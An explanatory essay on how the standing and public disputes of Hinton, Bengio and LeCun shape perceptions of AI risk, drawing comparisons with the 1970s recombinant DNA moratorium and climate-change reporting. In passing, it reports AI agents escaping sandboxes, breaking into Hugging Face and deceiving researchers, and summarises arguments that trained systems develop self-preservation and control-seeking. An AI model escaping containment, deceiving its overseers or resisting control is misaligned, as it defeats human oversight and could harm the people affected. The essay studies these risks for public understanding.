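# How the prestige and public disagreements of AI pioneers shape perceptions of AI risk

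## The pioneers, the risk they dispute, and how influence is measured

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who developed deep learning, the technique of training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Nearly every current AI system depends on it. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the press was calling them the "godfathers" of AI some years before they publicly disagreed about its dangers.

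Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. LeCun calls that science fiction. Since all three hold the same prize for the same work, a layperson looking to defer to an expert cannot choose between them on credentials. Journalists, voters and legislators have had to form a view anyway. Measuring how much the three men's standing and their disagreement have each affected those views is harder than the volume of coverage might suggest.

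### Three careers

Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist at the University of Toronto. In 1986, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, he published the paper that popularised backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and then adjusts the connection. He joined Google in 2013 and resigned ten years later to talk freely about the risks of AI. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, calls foundational to modern machine learning. His alarm has grown since he left Google. He once thought a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and in September 2026 he told the BBC that it could be ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. When Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’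 of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him two months later whether AI could exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that", but that people could still do a lot to prevent it.

Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal while Hinton and LeCun took posts at Google and Facebook. His early work included neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a text, a forerunner of today's chatbots, and he co-invented generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce convincing images by trying to fool another. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) describes him as the most cited scientist alive. For years he played down colleagues' warnings. In an open letter to fellow researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) attributes this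 to motivated reasoning, writing that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made that impossible. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build a different and safer kind of advanced AI. Canada and Germany awarded it $300 million in September 2026. In an interview that month, published in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he said that humanity was losing control of the technology and named the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" among possible results.

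LeCun, who is French, worked at Bell Labs in the late 1980s and 1990s on convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters across every part of an image and so learn to recognise a shape wherever it appears. Banks used them to read handwritten cheques. He became a professor at New York University, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, and served as the company's chief AI scientist. He has since left to found AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds "world models" for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). These systems learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and LeCun thinks AI needs them before it can understand the physical world. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

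### What exactly they disagree about

The three differ sharply on one question, somewhat on another, and hardly at all on a third that people often take to be the centre of the dispute. Headlines simplify this into a quarrel about whether AI is dangerous.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about timing. Bojić (2025), in *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, compared two long interviews with each man and found that Hinton and Bengio described timelines of roughly 5 to 20 years. LeCun accepted that machines will eventually be smarter than people. But in a post that VentureBeat quoted during the pioneers' public exchanges of 2023, he rejected the belief that superhuman AI is "just around the corner" and will look like today's language models. He argued similarly in Seoul in October 2026, saying that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful AI could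 appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said there that current systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large, because the step Hinton fears most is AI that can develop its own successor without human help, and much of that work is mathematics and software.

The sharpest difference is over whether an advanced system would resist control. LeCun argues that domination requires "hard-wired drives", which engineers can leave out. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, explains why leaving them out might not be enough. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, most of it by people pursuing goals of their own. They then train it by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward. The resulting system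 searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, and a larger system with more training searches better. Staying in operation and gaining control over its circumstances would help it achieve almost any goal, so self-preservation can appear even if nobody put it there. (Bengio adds that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.) Hinton makes much the same argument about subgoals, the intermediate aims a system works out for itself to reach the goal it was given. He told the *Atlantic* that a very intelligent AI would often take control away from people simply because "that's the way to get stuff done" (interview summarised in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

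The two sides interpret the same event differently. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act on their own to complete a task) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In his post, Bengio refers to recent incidents in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. LeCun's explanation fits the agents' instructions fairly well, since their task was to find a way to exploit a software flaw. It fits less well with Hinton's point that the agents also deceived the human researchers about what they had done, which nobody had asked them to do.

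LeCun, Bengio and Hinton all allow that people could design a safe AI, so they are closer on this question than their tone implies. LeCun said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Bengio writes that the present course is not inevitable and that better governance and a different way of training could correct it; LawZero exists on that premise. Hinton thinks people might be safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern were their well-being, which it currently is not. They differ on whether safe design will come through ordinary engineering or only if companies change course in time. The aviation in LeCun's comparison became safe largely because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could fix the cause. Hinton's reply, in effect, is that an AI takeover would leave nobody to investigate. Constantin (2026),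 in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes him as saying, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

### Numbers and terms

An existential risk from AI is the possibility that it kills all humans, or that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. A person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe is half-jokingly called p(doom).

Hinton's risk estimate is the most famous. He first put it at about 10 per cent in 2023 and raised it a year later, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a column on the Phoenix site, and by October 2026 he was giving 10 to 20 per cent for extinction in the coming decades. The figures do not all measure the same thing, because the 2023 estimate was of "catastrophic consequences", which need not mean extinction. Hinton does not claim to have calculated any of them. In the BBC interview he called 10 per cent a not unreasonable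 guess, said that 1 per cent would be silly, and admitted that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate.

Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked the number on this ground, saying that a figure does not become scientific because a scientist utters it. He is right, and Hinton more or less concedes the point. He told the *Guardian* that he was trying to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. But Huang himself puts the risk at zero, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. That is a much stronger claim than 10 per cent and needs at least as much support.

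Huang's objection concerns what researchers call source credibility, which is how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. An audience can accept a speaker's expertise and still distrust them. Few people doubt that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun understand neural networks, so their critics tend to question their motives. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Critics could say the same of LeCun, whose company sells an alternative to the language models he disparages, and of Bengio, whose non-profit raises money on the premise that existing models are unsafe. Hinton left Google before he began his warnings, which may be one reason journalists find him so persuasive, though that is a guess.

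A messenger effect is a difference in how an audience responds to the same message depending on who appears to have written it. Perceived consensus is the share of experts that a person believes agree on a question, whatever the true share. Someone who watches Hinton debate LeCun may conclude that the field is evenly split, a risk familiar from the false balance of older climate reporting. Someone who reads that two of the three laureates are worried may conclude that two thirds of experts are. Neither inference is sound, because three famous people are not a representative sample of the field. Policy uptake is the use of an expert's argument in a law, veto, hearing or official report.

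### How a warning could reach a law

In the usual account of influence, a researcher issues a warning, and reporters decide whether to cover it and whom to quote against it. Some people notice the coverage, and some of those believe it and still care about it when they are polled or vote. Lawmakers then respond to the public's worry, or to what they think it is. Any step can fail. For example, heavy coverage might change no minds, and people who say in surveys that they worry about AI might never vote on it.

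A pioneer can also influence policymakers directly, without first changing public opinion. On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a closed briefing for US senators, and afterwards he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He later said that one argument, a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe, had resonated with the lawmakers. If a senator now proposes an agency on that model, public opinion may have had nothing to do with it. However, speakers are poor judges of their own effect on an audience, and Hinton's impression is not yet evidence that the argument has influenced policy.

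### What each method can show

Suppose researchers run a survey experiment with 1,500 people, assigning each at random to one of three groups. All three groups read the same short paragraph, which says that AI systems may soon act against the wishes of the people who run them and that governments should test the systems independently before release. One group is told that the words are a Nobel laureate's, another that they are those of the head of an AI company, and the third sees no name. Everyone then rates their worry about AI from 0 to 10. If the averages were 6.1 for the laureate, 5.3 for the company head and 5.6 for no name, the laureate's messenger effect would be half a point, measured against the unsigned text.

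Two groups of 500 will usually differ somewhat by chance. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 2.5 × √(2/500), or about 0.16, and the 95 per cent margin is about 0.31 either way. The laureate's half-point difference is larger than that margin, and the company head's 0.3-point deficit is slightly smaller. The direction of the company head's effect is also hard to predict, because a warning against one's own product might seem unusually honest or might look like a sales pitch. Huang suspects something like the latter when he attributes ulterior reasons to AI leaders who talk about doomsday.

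The main strength of the design is random assignment. The groups differ only by chance and by the name they saw, so the name must have caused any difference larger than chance would explain. But the participants had to read the paragraph, and they answered minutes later. Outside the study, many would never have seen it, and those who did might have read LeCun's rebuttal in the same article. Researchers can add a group that reads both men's views, which would test the effect of the disagreement as well as the prestige. They still could not learn from this how much a decade of headlines has affected perceptions of AI risk.

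Repeated polls come closer to real life. Pollsters ask a new sample the same question every few months and track how the answers change, but they can't tell from this why the answers changed. In September 2026 alone, Hinton gave his BBC interview and briefed the senators, OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, and staff resigned from AI companies with public warnings. If worry rose between August and October, any or all of these events could be the cause.

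Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios drawn from a set of 71. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. The paper also cites Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' public statements can amplify fear of threats such as extinction. If that is right, the public may be hearing more from the most worried experts than from typical ones. The survey is compatible with that explanation but cannot test it, because it did not measure which experts the respondents had heard. As a single survey, it also cannot show whether perceptions changed over time.

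Content analysis studies the press itself. Coders take a sample of news items and record, by fixed rules, who appears in them, how they are labelled, and whether a critic gets a reply. Done well, this shows what editors put in front of readers, but not what readers noticed or believed, and the results depend heavily on the sample. Bojić's comparison of the pioneers, which uses a similar but looser method, illustrates the problem. He counted 28 passages on existential and long-term risk in Hinton's interviews and five in LeCun's, none of which endorsed a risk of extinction. The contrast is large and surely real. But one person did all the coding, and the totals depend partly on what the interviewers chose to ask. Both of LeCun's interviews also date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of whether his view was changing.

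To measure influence on policy, researchers mostly search bills, hearing transcripts and veto statements for a pioneer's name or argument. A citation shows that an official found the argument useful, but not that it changed the official's decision, since politicians also look for famous scientists who agree with them.

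## Genetics, 1973 to 2019: scientists who call for a halt and colleagues who disagree

The founders of genetic engineering warned the public about their own work and then quarrelled over the warning, as AI's founders later did. In the 1970s, biologists who had just learned to splice genes asked laboratories everywhere to stop certain experiments, and the laboratories stopped. Within three years Nobel laureates were attacking one another in the press, and a city council and the US Congress had to decide which of them to believe. Biologists now know how the feared experiments turned out, whereas the outcome of AI is still unknown.

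### What the gene-splicers feared

A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one that leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it cuts can join, even if they come from different species. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, of Stanford University, used it to combine two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome. They put the hybrid ring into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, which copied it every time it divided. DNA joined this way is called recombinant. Within about a year, scientists were also using *E. coli* to copy toad genes.

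Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, faced questions about the danger before the technique was ready. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to ask why Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in people. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but he talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment some months later, according to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack called the situation "pre-Hiroshima". Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. Accidents were easy to imagine because researchers still moved cultures by sucking them up glass tubes, with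 a plug of cotton between the microbes and their mouths.

Alarm became widespread in June 1973, when Boyer described the splicing at a conference in New Hampshire. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to chair a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. *E. coli* swaps genes with other microbes, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread through human, animal or plant populations. The eleven signers asked the NIH to write safety guidelines and called for an international meeting. They admitted that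 they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be giving up worthwhile research.

Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, as did James Watson, who had worked out the double-helix structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Their unity was partly negotiated. According to an account that Fredrickson repeats, Berg had left Cohen off the committee, and Cohen, fearing for his research, threatened to publish a rival letter until Berg invited him to sign.

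Scientists everywhere observed the halt. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and notes that many scientists protested but still complied. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, went further and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop plasmid experiments he had already begun. The timing may have mattered, because some of the people asking Cohen for plasmids were planning the tumour-virus work that Berg had given up, according to *Doomsday*, a 1977 Time cover story.

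### Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests himself. About 150 scientists came, around 90 of them American and nearly all molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers. Sixteen journalists could attend if they agreed to file no stories until it ended. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decision. Berg had apparently invited one of its members, who did not come. Another member, Jonathan King, thought attending would have been "a set-up", with one left-winger among 150 people. Sydney Brenner, the British biologist on the organising committee, later said that most participants read the letter and threw it away.

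The organisers kept germ warfare and the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people off the agenda. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that they left out the ethical questions deliberately, because time was short and such uses seemed remote. (Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, was another organiser.) David Baltimore, who opened the conference, called the technique possibly the most potent one available for biological weapons and added that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". One of the non-scientists present, writing in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), reports that participants at a reunion 25 years later thought the conference had succeeded only because its organisers had confined it to safety. That may well be right, but it also meant that the conference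 did not discuss germ warfare when, as Cobb notes, the Soviet Union had already begun a programme to build biological weapons with recombinant DNA.

Even within those limits, the participants argued for three days. When a working group proposed elaborate restrictions, Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British laboratory for intestinal infections, demanded a show of hands from members with experience of organisms that cause epidemics. Most had very little. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that the proposals would become law. Then Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped start seven months earlier, and Singer immediately stood up and asked what had changed.

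Two things made agreement possible. Brenner promoted "biological containment", the use of microbes so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers explained what might happen to a researcher whose experiment hurt someone. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. On the last morning they approved a provisional statement of rules, with four or five votes against. Watson, Cohen and Lederberg were among the opponents, although Watson and Cohen had been among the eleven people who called for the halt.

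*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching containment to the estimated risk. The lowest of four levels required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of all waste. Even with these precautions, scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of a culture able to make something harmful. Berg and colleagues expected to revise all of these rules as evidence came in.

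An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference closed. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by physical security and graded the weakened bacteria separately. They applied to researchers with federal funding, so they did not cover industrial laboratories.

### Laureates against laureates

By then scientists as eminent as those at Asilomar were objecting to recombinant DNA research altogether. Erwin Chargaff, a retired Columbia University biochemist whose measurements of DNA had helped Watson and Crick discover its structure, asked whether anyone had the right to "counteract, irreversibly, the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy a few scientists. George Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize for work on vision, made a similar case to the public. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, Wald (1976)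 began with the three billion years evolution had taken, an "exceedingly painful process" in which many creatures had died out. He also argued that removing carcinogens from the environment would do more against cancer than studying genes. His wife, the Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard, campaigned with him.

On the other side, Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, was so sure the technique was safe that he offered to drink recombinant DNA. The chemist John Abelson pointed out in 1977 that five years of work had produced no reported infections. That was a good answer to the 1974 letter but not to Chargaff, who was asking whether people should move genes between species at all. Both disputes were known as the recombinant DNA controversy, and a newspaper reader could easily have taken Chargaff and Berg for allies.

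Watson had changed his position the most. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if cancer could be controlled, and Watson replied that he could not accept them so easily. By 1977 he was calling critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents", and he told reporters that the moratorium had been "a silly emotional response". Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, sets that remark beside the toll the affair took on Berg. Watson directed Cold Spring Harbor, where tumour viruses were a main subject, so he had something to lose from the rules. He may also have been right about the risk. In February 1975, though, he had little more evidence than when he signed the letter, as Singer's question implied.

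The animosity spread beyond senior scientists. Time reported that a Harvard graduate student's thesis adviser had disowned her for joining the debate, and that protesters chanting "We shall not be cloned" had taken over the stage at a National Academy forum.

Time said that newspapers paid scant attention until Asilomar and then "erupted with scare headlines", while Fredrickson remembered the journalists who attended as respectful, even laudatory. Both could be true, since those sixteen journalists did not write most of the later coverage. Neither account includes a count of articles or a poll of readers, so the accounts give only an impression of how alarmed the public was and how much of that alarm came from the scientists' own warnings. The closest thing to polling in Fredrickson's history is a September 1973 editorial in *Science*, published before the controversy, in which the sociologist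 Amitai Etzioni concluded from a survey of confidence in institutions that friends of science had no grounds for "hysterical alarm".

It is easier to trace what alarmed the public than how large the alarm was. In 1975 a *New York Times* article on recombinant DNA mentioned armies of obedient slaves. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the American and German debates, cites the article as one example of how the public connected the bacterial experiments with older speculation about redesigning human beings. The organisers of Asilomar had chosen not to discuss that subject.

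### Cambridge decides for itself

The dispute first reached a legislature in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harvard wanted to convert a laboratory for work that required a higher level of containment. Some of its biologists objected, a local weekly ran an exposé, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who already disliked Harvard, called a public hearing. He warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to Cambridge Day.

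The hearing opened on 23 June 1976 with high-school students singing "This Land is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room, himself included, did not understand the abbreviations. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the proceedings, records the exchange. The molecular biologist Mark Ptashne spoke for the laboratory, and Singer also testified.

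Vellucci wanted a two-year ban, but on 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work only, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. Harvard and MIT complied. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

Many people advised Sullivan to appoint some supporters of the research, some opponents and a few neutrals. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) wrote that he had rejected this idea because it would build antagonism into the board. He appointed ordinary residents instead. *Time* reported eight members, while Lev-Ari (2016), in *The late Cambridge Mayor Alfred Vellucci welcomed Life Sciences Labs to Cambridge*, counts nine, including a nun and a nurse. The members spent the late summer and autumn learning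 the biology and questioning scientists from both camps, and in November they heard the two sides debate the hazards.

In January 1977, two days before the board was due to report, Vellucci was preparing to ask for a three-month extension of the moratorium, according to Dalton's *Vellucci Calls For Extension Of DNA Ban* in Harvard's student newspaper. The board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratory technicians would sit on each institution's safety committee, staff would receive safety training, and a new city biohazards committee would oversee the work. Experiments that needed more containment than P3 would not be allowed in the city. In February the council passed an ordinance along these lines over the mayor's opposition.

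Wald, whose side had lost, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, praised it too. Both had given their opinions to people with no reputation in the field, and both accepted the decision. This is one case, in a city full of scientists, and a less sober board might have pleased nobody. But the residents could not rank a Nobel laureate above a Harvard biochemist and did not try to. They asked what could go wrong and what precaution would deal with it. California's legislators later faced rival experts of similar standing when they took up bills on AI.

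### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months after Asilomar and complained that scientists had been making public policy in private. By March 1977 Congress had several bills to consider. Fredrickson was the first witness on three of them (House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, 1977). Many researchers were now urging Congress to set uniform national rules, because after Cambridge they feared that every town would write its own.

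Kennedy's bill went much further than they had in mind. It would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the plan. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that six of the commission's eleven members would have been non-biologists. Scientists also feared that states and cities would remain free to impose tougher limits or ban the work.

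At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. The journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the bills were advancing just as several people who had first sounded the alarm became convinced that the work could be done safely. They were now lobbying against the strictest provisions. Kennedy abandoned his own bill that autumn.

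The House kept trying to pass a law in 1978. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a summary Zimmerman wrote as a member of the subcommittee's staff, describes a modest measure that would have extended the NIH safety rules to all laboratories, including private ones, for two years. Harvard lobbied for a clause to override local rules and withdrew its support for the bill when an amendment weakened the clause. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full House committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill, according to The Harvard Crimson. Berg circulated a letter in which he called the fears of 1974 exaggerated and any special law unnecessary. No bill passed. At the end of 1978 the NIH began to relax its guidelines, and Berg soon commended a senator for opposing "oppressive legislation to control scientific research".

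The scientists' change of mind probably weighed heavily with legislators. People who raise an alarm and later say the danger was smaller than they thought are unusually credible, because they are admitting a mistake. But these scientists also wanted to get on with their research, and the new data, the universities' lobbying and the dispute over local powers all pushed against a law in the same months. We cannot tell from the record which of these would have been enough to prevent one.

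### Editing human embryos

Some of the same scientists considered a halt again forty years later, after CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen site, had made it practical to change the genes of human embryos and so of their descendants. Biologists and ethicists, including Berg and Baltimore, met in Napa, California, in January 2015 and published a statement that April. Hurlbut (2015), in *Limits of Responsibility*, describes it as a call for a worldwide moratorium on heritable modification. That December, an international summit chaired by Baltimore concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed to it.

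In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries wrote in *Nature* that governments should ban such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. The signers included Berg and Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. Jennifer Doudna, Charpentier's collaborator in the founding work, did not sign and argued for strict regulation instead. Baltimore thought a moratorium too rigid.

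Charpentier and Doudna shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2020, which makes them the closest precedent for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Their disagreement was much smaller, however. In 2019 both opposed making edited babies but disagreed about how to prevent it, whereas Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is a real possibility.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A sceptic about AI risk can fairly point out that famous scientists alarmed the public in 1974 about a hazard that never appeared. Berg and Singer concede that they knew of no harm to public health after "literally millions of experiments", and that the colleagues who had seen no risk were right. Fredrickson would object to holding this against the scientists who raised the alarm, since nobody could have known it in 1975. That seems fair when judging the people involved. But anyone estimating how often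 eminent scientists' alarms prove justified has to count the outcome, though it is only one case. They should also count the weapons programme that participants at Asilomar did not discuss.

The 1974 signers had a power that the AI pioneers lack, because they could carry out much of their request by stopping their own work. They asked colleagues to join them in putting off experiments, in a field where a handful of laboratories had the materials and the NIH paid for much of the work. Their willingness to delay their own research also made their warning more credible. Hinton could not stop Google's research by resigning. Companies build the most capable AI systems, and none of the leading ones paused when an open letter asked them to in 2023. Bengio's appeal to researchers to leave those companies is closer to Berg's approach, since it asks people to withhold their own labour, but others can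 take their places. He Jiankui had already shown how little a scientific consensus can do to stop one determined person who has the means.

Geneticists could also test their fear fairly quickly, even though they had agreed not to do the experiments that would show whether recombinant microbes were dangerous. They studied the host bacterium instead. Researchers had volunteers swallow ordinary K-12 and tracked how long it survived in the gut and whether it passed on its plasmids. Laboratories were using the same kind of bacteria, so the results bore directly on the danger, and people like Anderson, who studied infections and had no stake in gene-splicing, could judge them. Hinton and Bengio fear systems more capable than any that exist, so a good safety record for present models would be weaker evidence about the danger they fear. AI companies do test their agents in sandboxes, which are a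 counterpart to the weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories of 1975, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026.

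## Climate change, 1988 to 2026: dissenters, balanced reporting and perceived consensus

Hardly anyone measured what the public made of the dispute over gene-splicing, but researchers have measured the dispute over global warming at almost every stage of its nearly forty years. They have coded hundreds of newspaper articles by hand, counted names in about 100,000 more, and tested on thousands of people how a dissenting scientist affects readers' beliefs. Most of the hard evidence on how expert disputes affect the public comes from the climate dispute. It is an imperfect guide to the dispute over AI, though, because climate scientists mostly agreed and the dissenters were few.

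### Eminent physicists against the climatologists

In 1988 NASA climate scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that people were warming the planet and that governments should act immediately. The same year, the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) so that scientists from many countries could review the research for governments. In 1995 the panel reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate. Later surveys of climate scientists and of their published papers found about 97 per cent agreement that people were causing the warming.

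Three of the best-known American doubters were distinguished physicists. Frederick Seitz had done important work in solid-state physics and had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. William Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist, had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Robert Jastrow, an astrophysicist, had founded the NASA institute where Hansen worked. In 1984 they set up the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington to defend Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Five years later the institute published a report attributing most of the warming to the sun, and Nierenberg briefed White House staff on it.

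None of the three had made his name in climate research, although Nierenberg had chaired an Academy report on carbon dioxide. A reader comparing careers would still have ranked them above nearly every climatologist who disagreed with them. In 1996 Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting its own review process, and singled out Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter on human influence. Santer replied that he had edited the chapter in response to reviewers, as the panel's rules required. Few readers could check the drafts, so they had to decide whether to trust Seitz, a former president of the National Academy, or Santer, whom most of them had never heard of.

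Some of the dissenters had ties to industry. Seitz had advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on spending about $45 million on medical research, and the Marshall Institute later took money from ExxonMobil. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) describes a plan that leaked to the press in 1998. Representatives of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups had met at the American Petroleum Institute and proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations. They set aside $600,000 for media relations, and one of their measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

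In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that Seitz and his colleagues were motivated less by money than by Cold War anticommunism, and saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. If that is right, a reader who checked only who funded them would have misjudged them. Some dissenters also had relevant training. Richard Lindzen of MIT, a leading atmospheric physicist, argued that changes in tropical clouds would limit warming, though most of his colleagues thought he was wrong.

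### What the newspapers printed

False balance means giving two sides equal space when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly divided. Reporters have good reasons for quoting both sides. In politics, doing so is a basic protection against bias, and a reporter with a few hours and no scientific training cannot check a physicist's claim but can ask another physicist about it.

To find out how often this happened with global warming, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for news stories on the subject from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and took every sixth one, for a sample of 636. They separately coded a set of test articles and agreed 93 per cent of the time. They then compared the coverage with the IPCC's position.

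Of the articles, 340 addressed whether people were contributing to the warming. Among these, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural variation explained all of the warming. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, the treatment the Boykoffs thought closest to the science. About 6 per cent stressed the doubts, and another 6 per cent presented only the human contribution. The 53 per cent comes to about 180 articles, or 28 per cent of the full sample, though it is often quoted as if it described all the coverage.

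The Boykoffs also coded 367 articles on what governments should do about climate change and found that 78 per cent gave balanced accounts. That figure is larger than the one for coverage of the science, but it is weaker evidence of bias. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (Inkstain, 2008) accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that the Boykoffs conflated what the science says with what ought to be done about it. This is a good objection. Scientists can establish that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but whether to cut emissions by law or by voluntary agreement also depends on costs and politics, so a reporter can properly give both views equal room. Similarly, reporters can give equal room to supporters and opponents of an AI safety bill without distorting anything, even if giving equal room to two estimates of the danger is misleading.

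In 1988 and 1989 most articles stressed the human contribution to warming, and balanced treatment became usual only in 1990. The evidence for warming had not weakened in between. The Boykoffs attribute the change to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics whom reporters could now quote. They conclude that balanced coverage gave the US government room to delay action. That is plausible, but a count of articles cannot show it, because reporters were quoting government officials who were themselves asking for more research.

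Boykoff (2007), a later paper that adds television and extends the period studied to 2004, traces balanced reporting to more basic preferences in journalism. Editors like stories about particular people, with drama and something new. A dispute between two named scientists has all of these qualities, which widespread agreement lacks. On this account, a dispute between famous friends who shared a prize would attract coverage even if the rest of their field were nearly unanimous.

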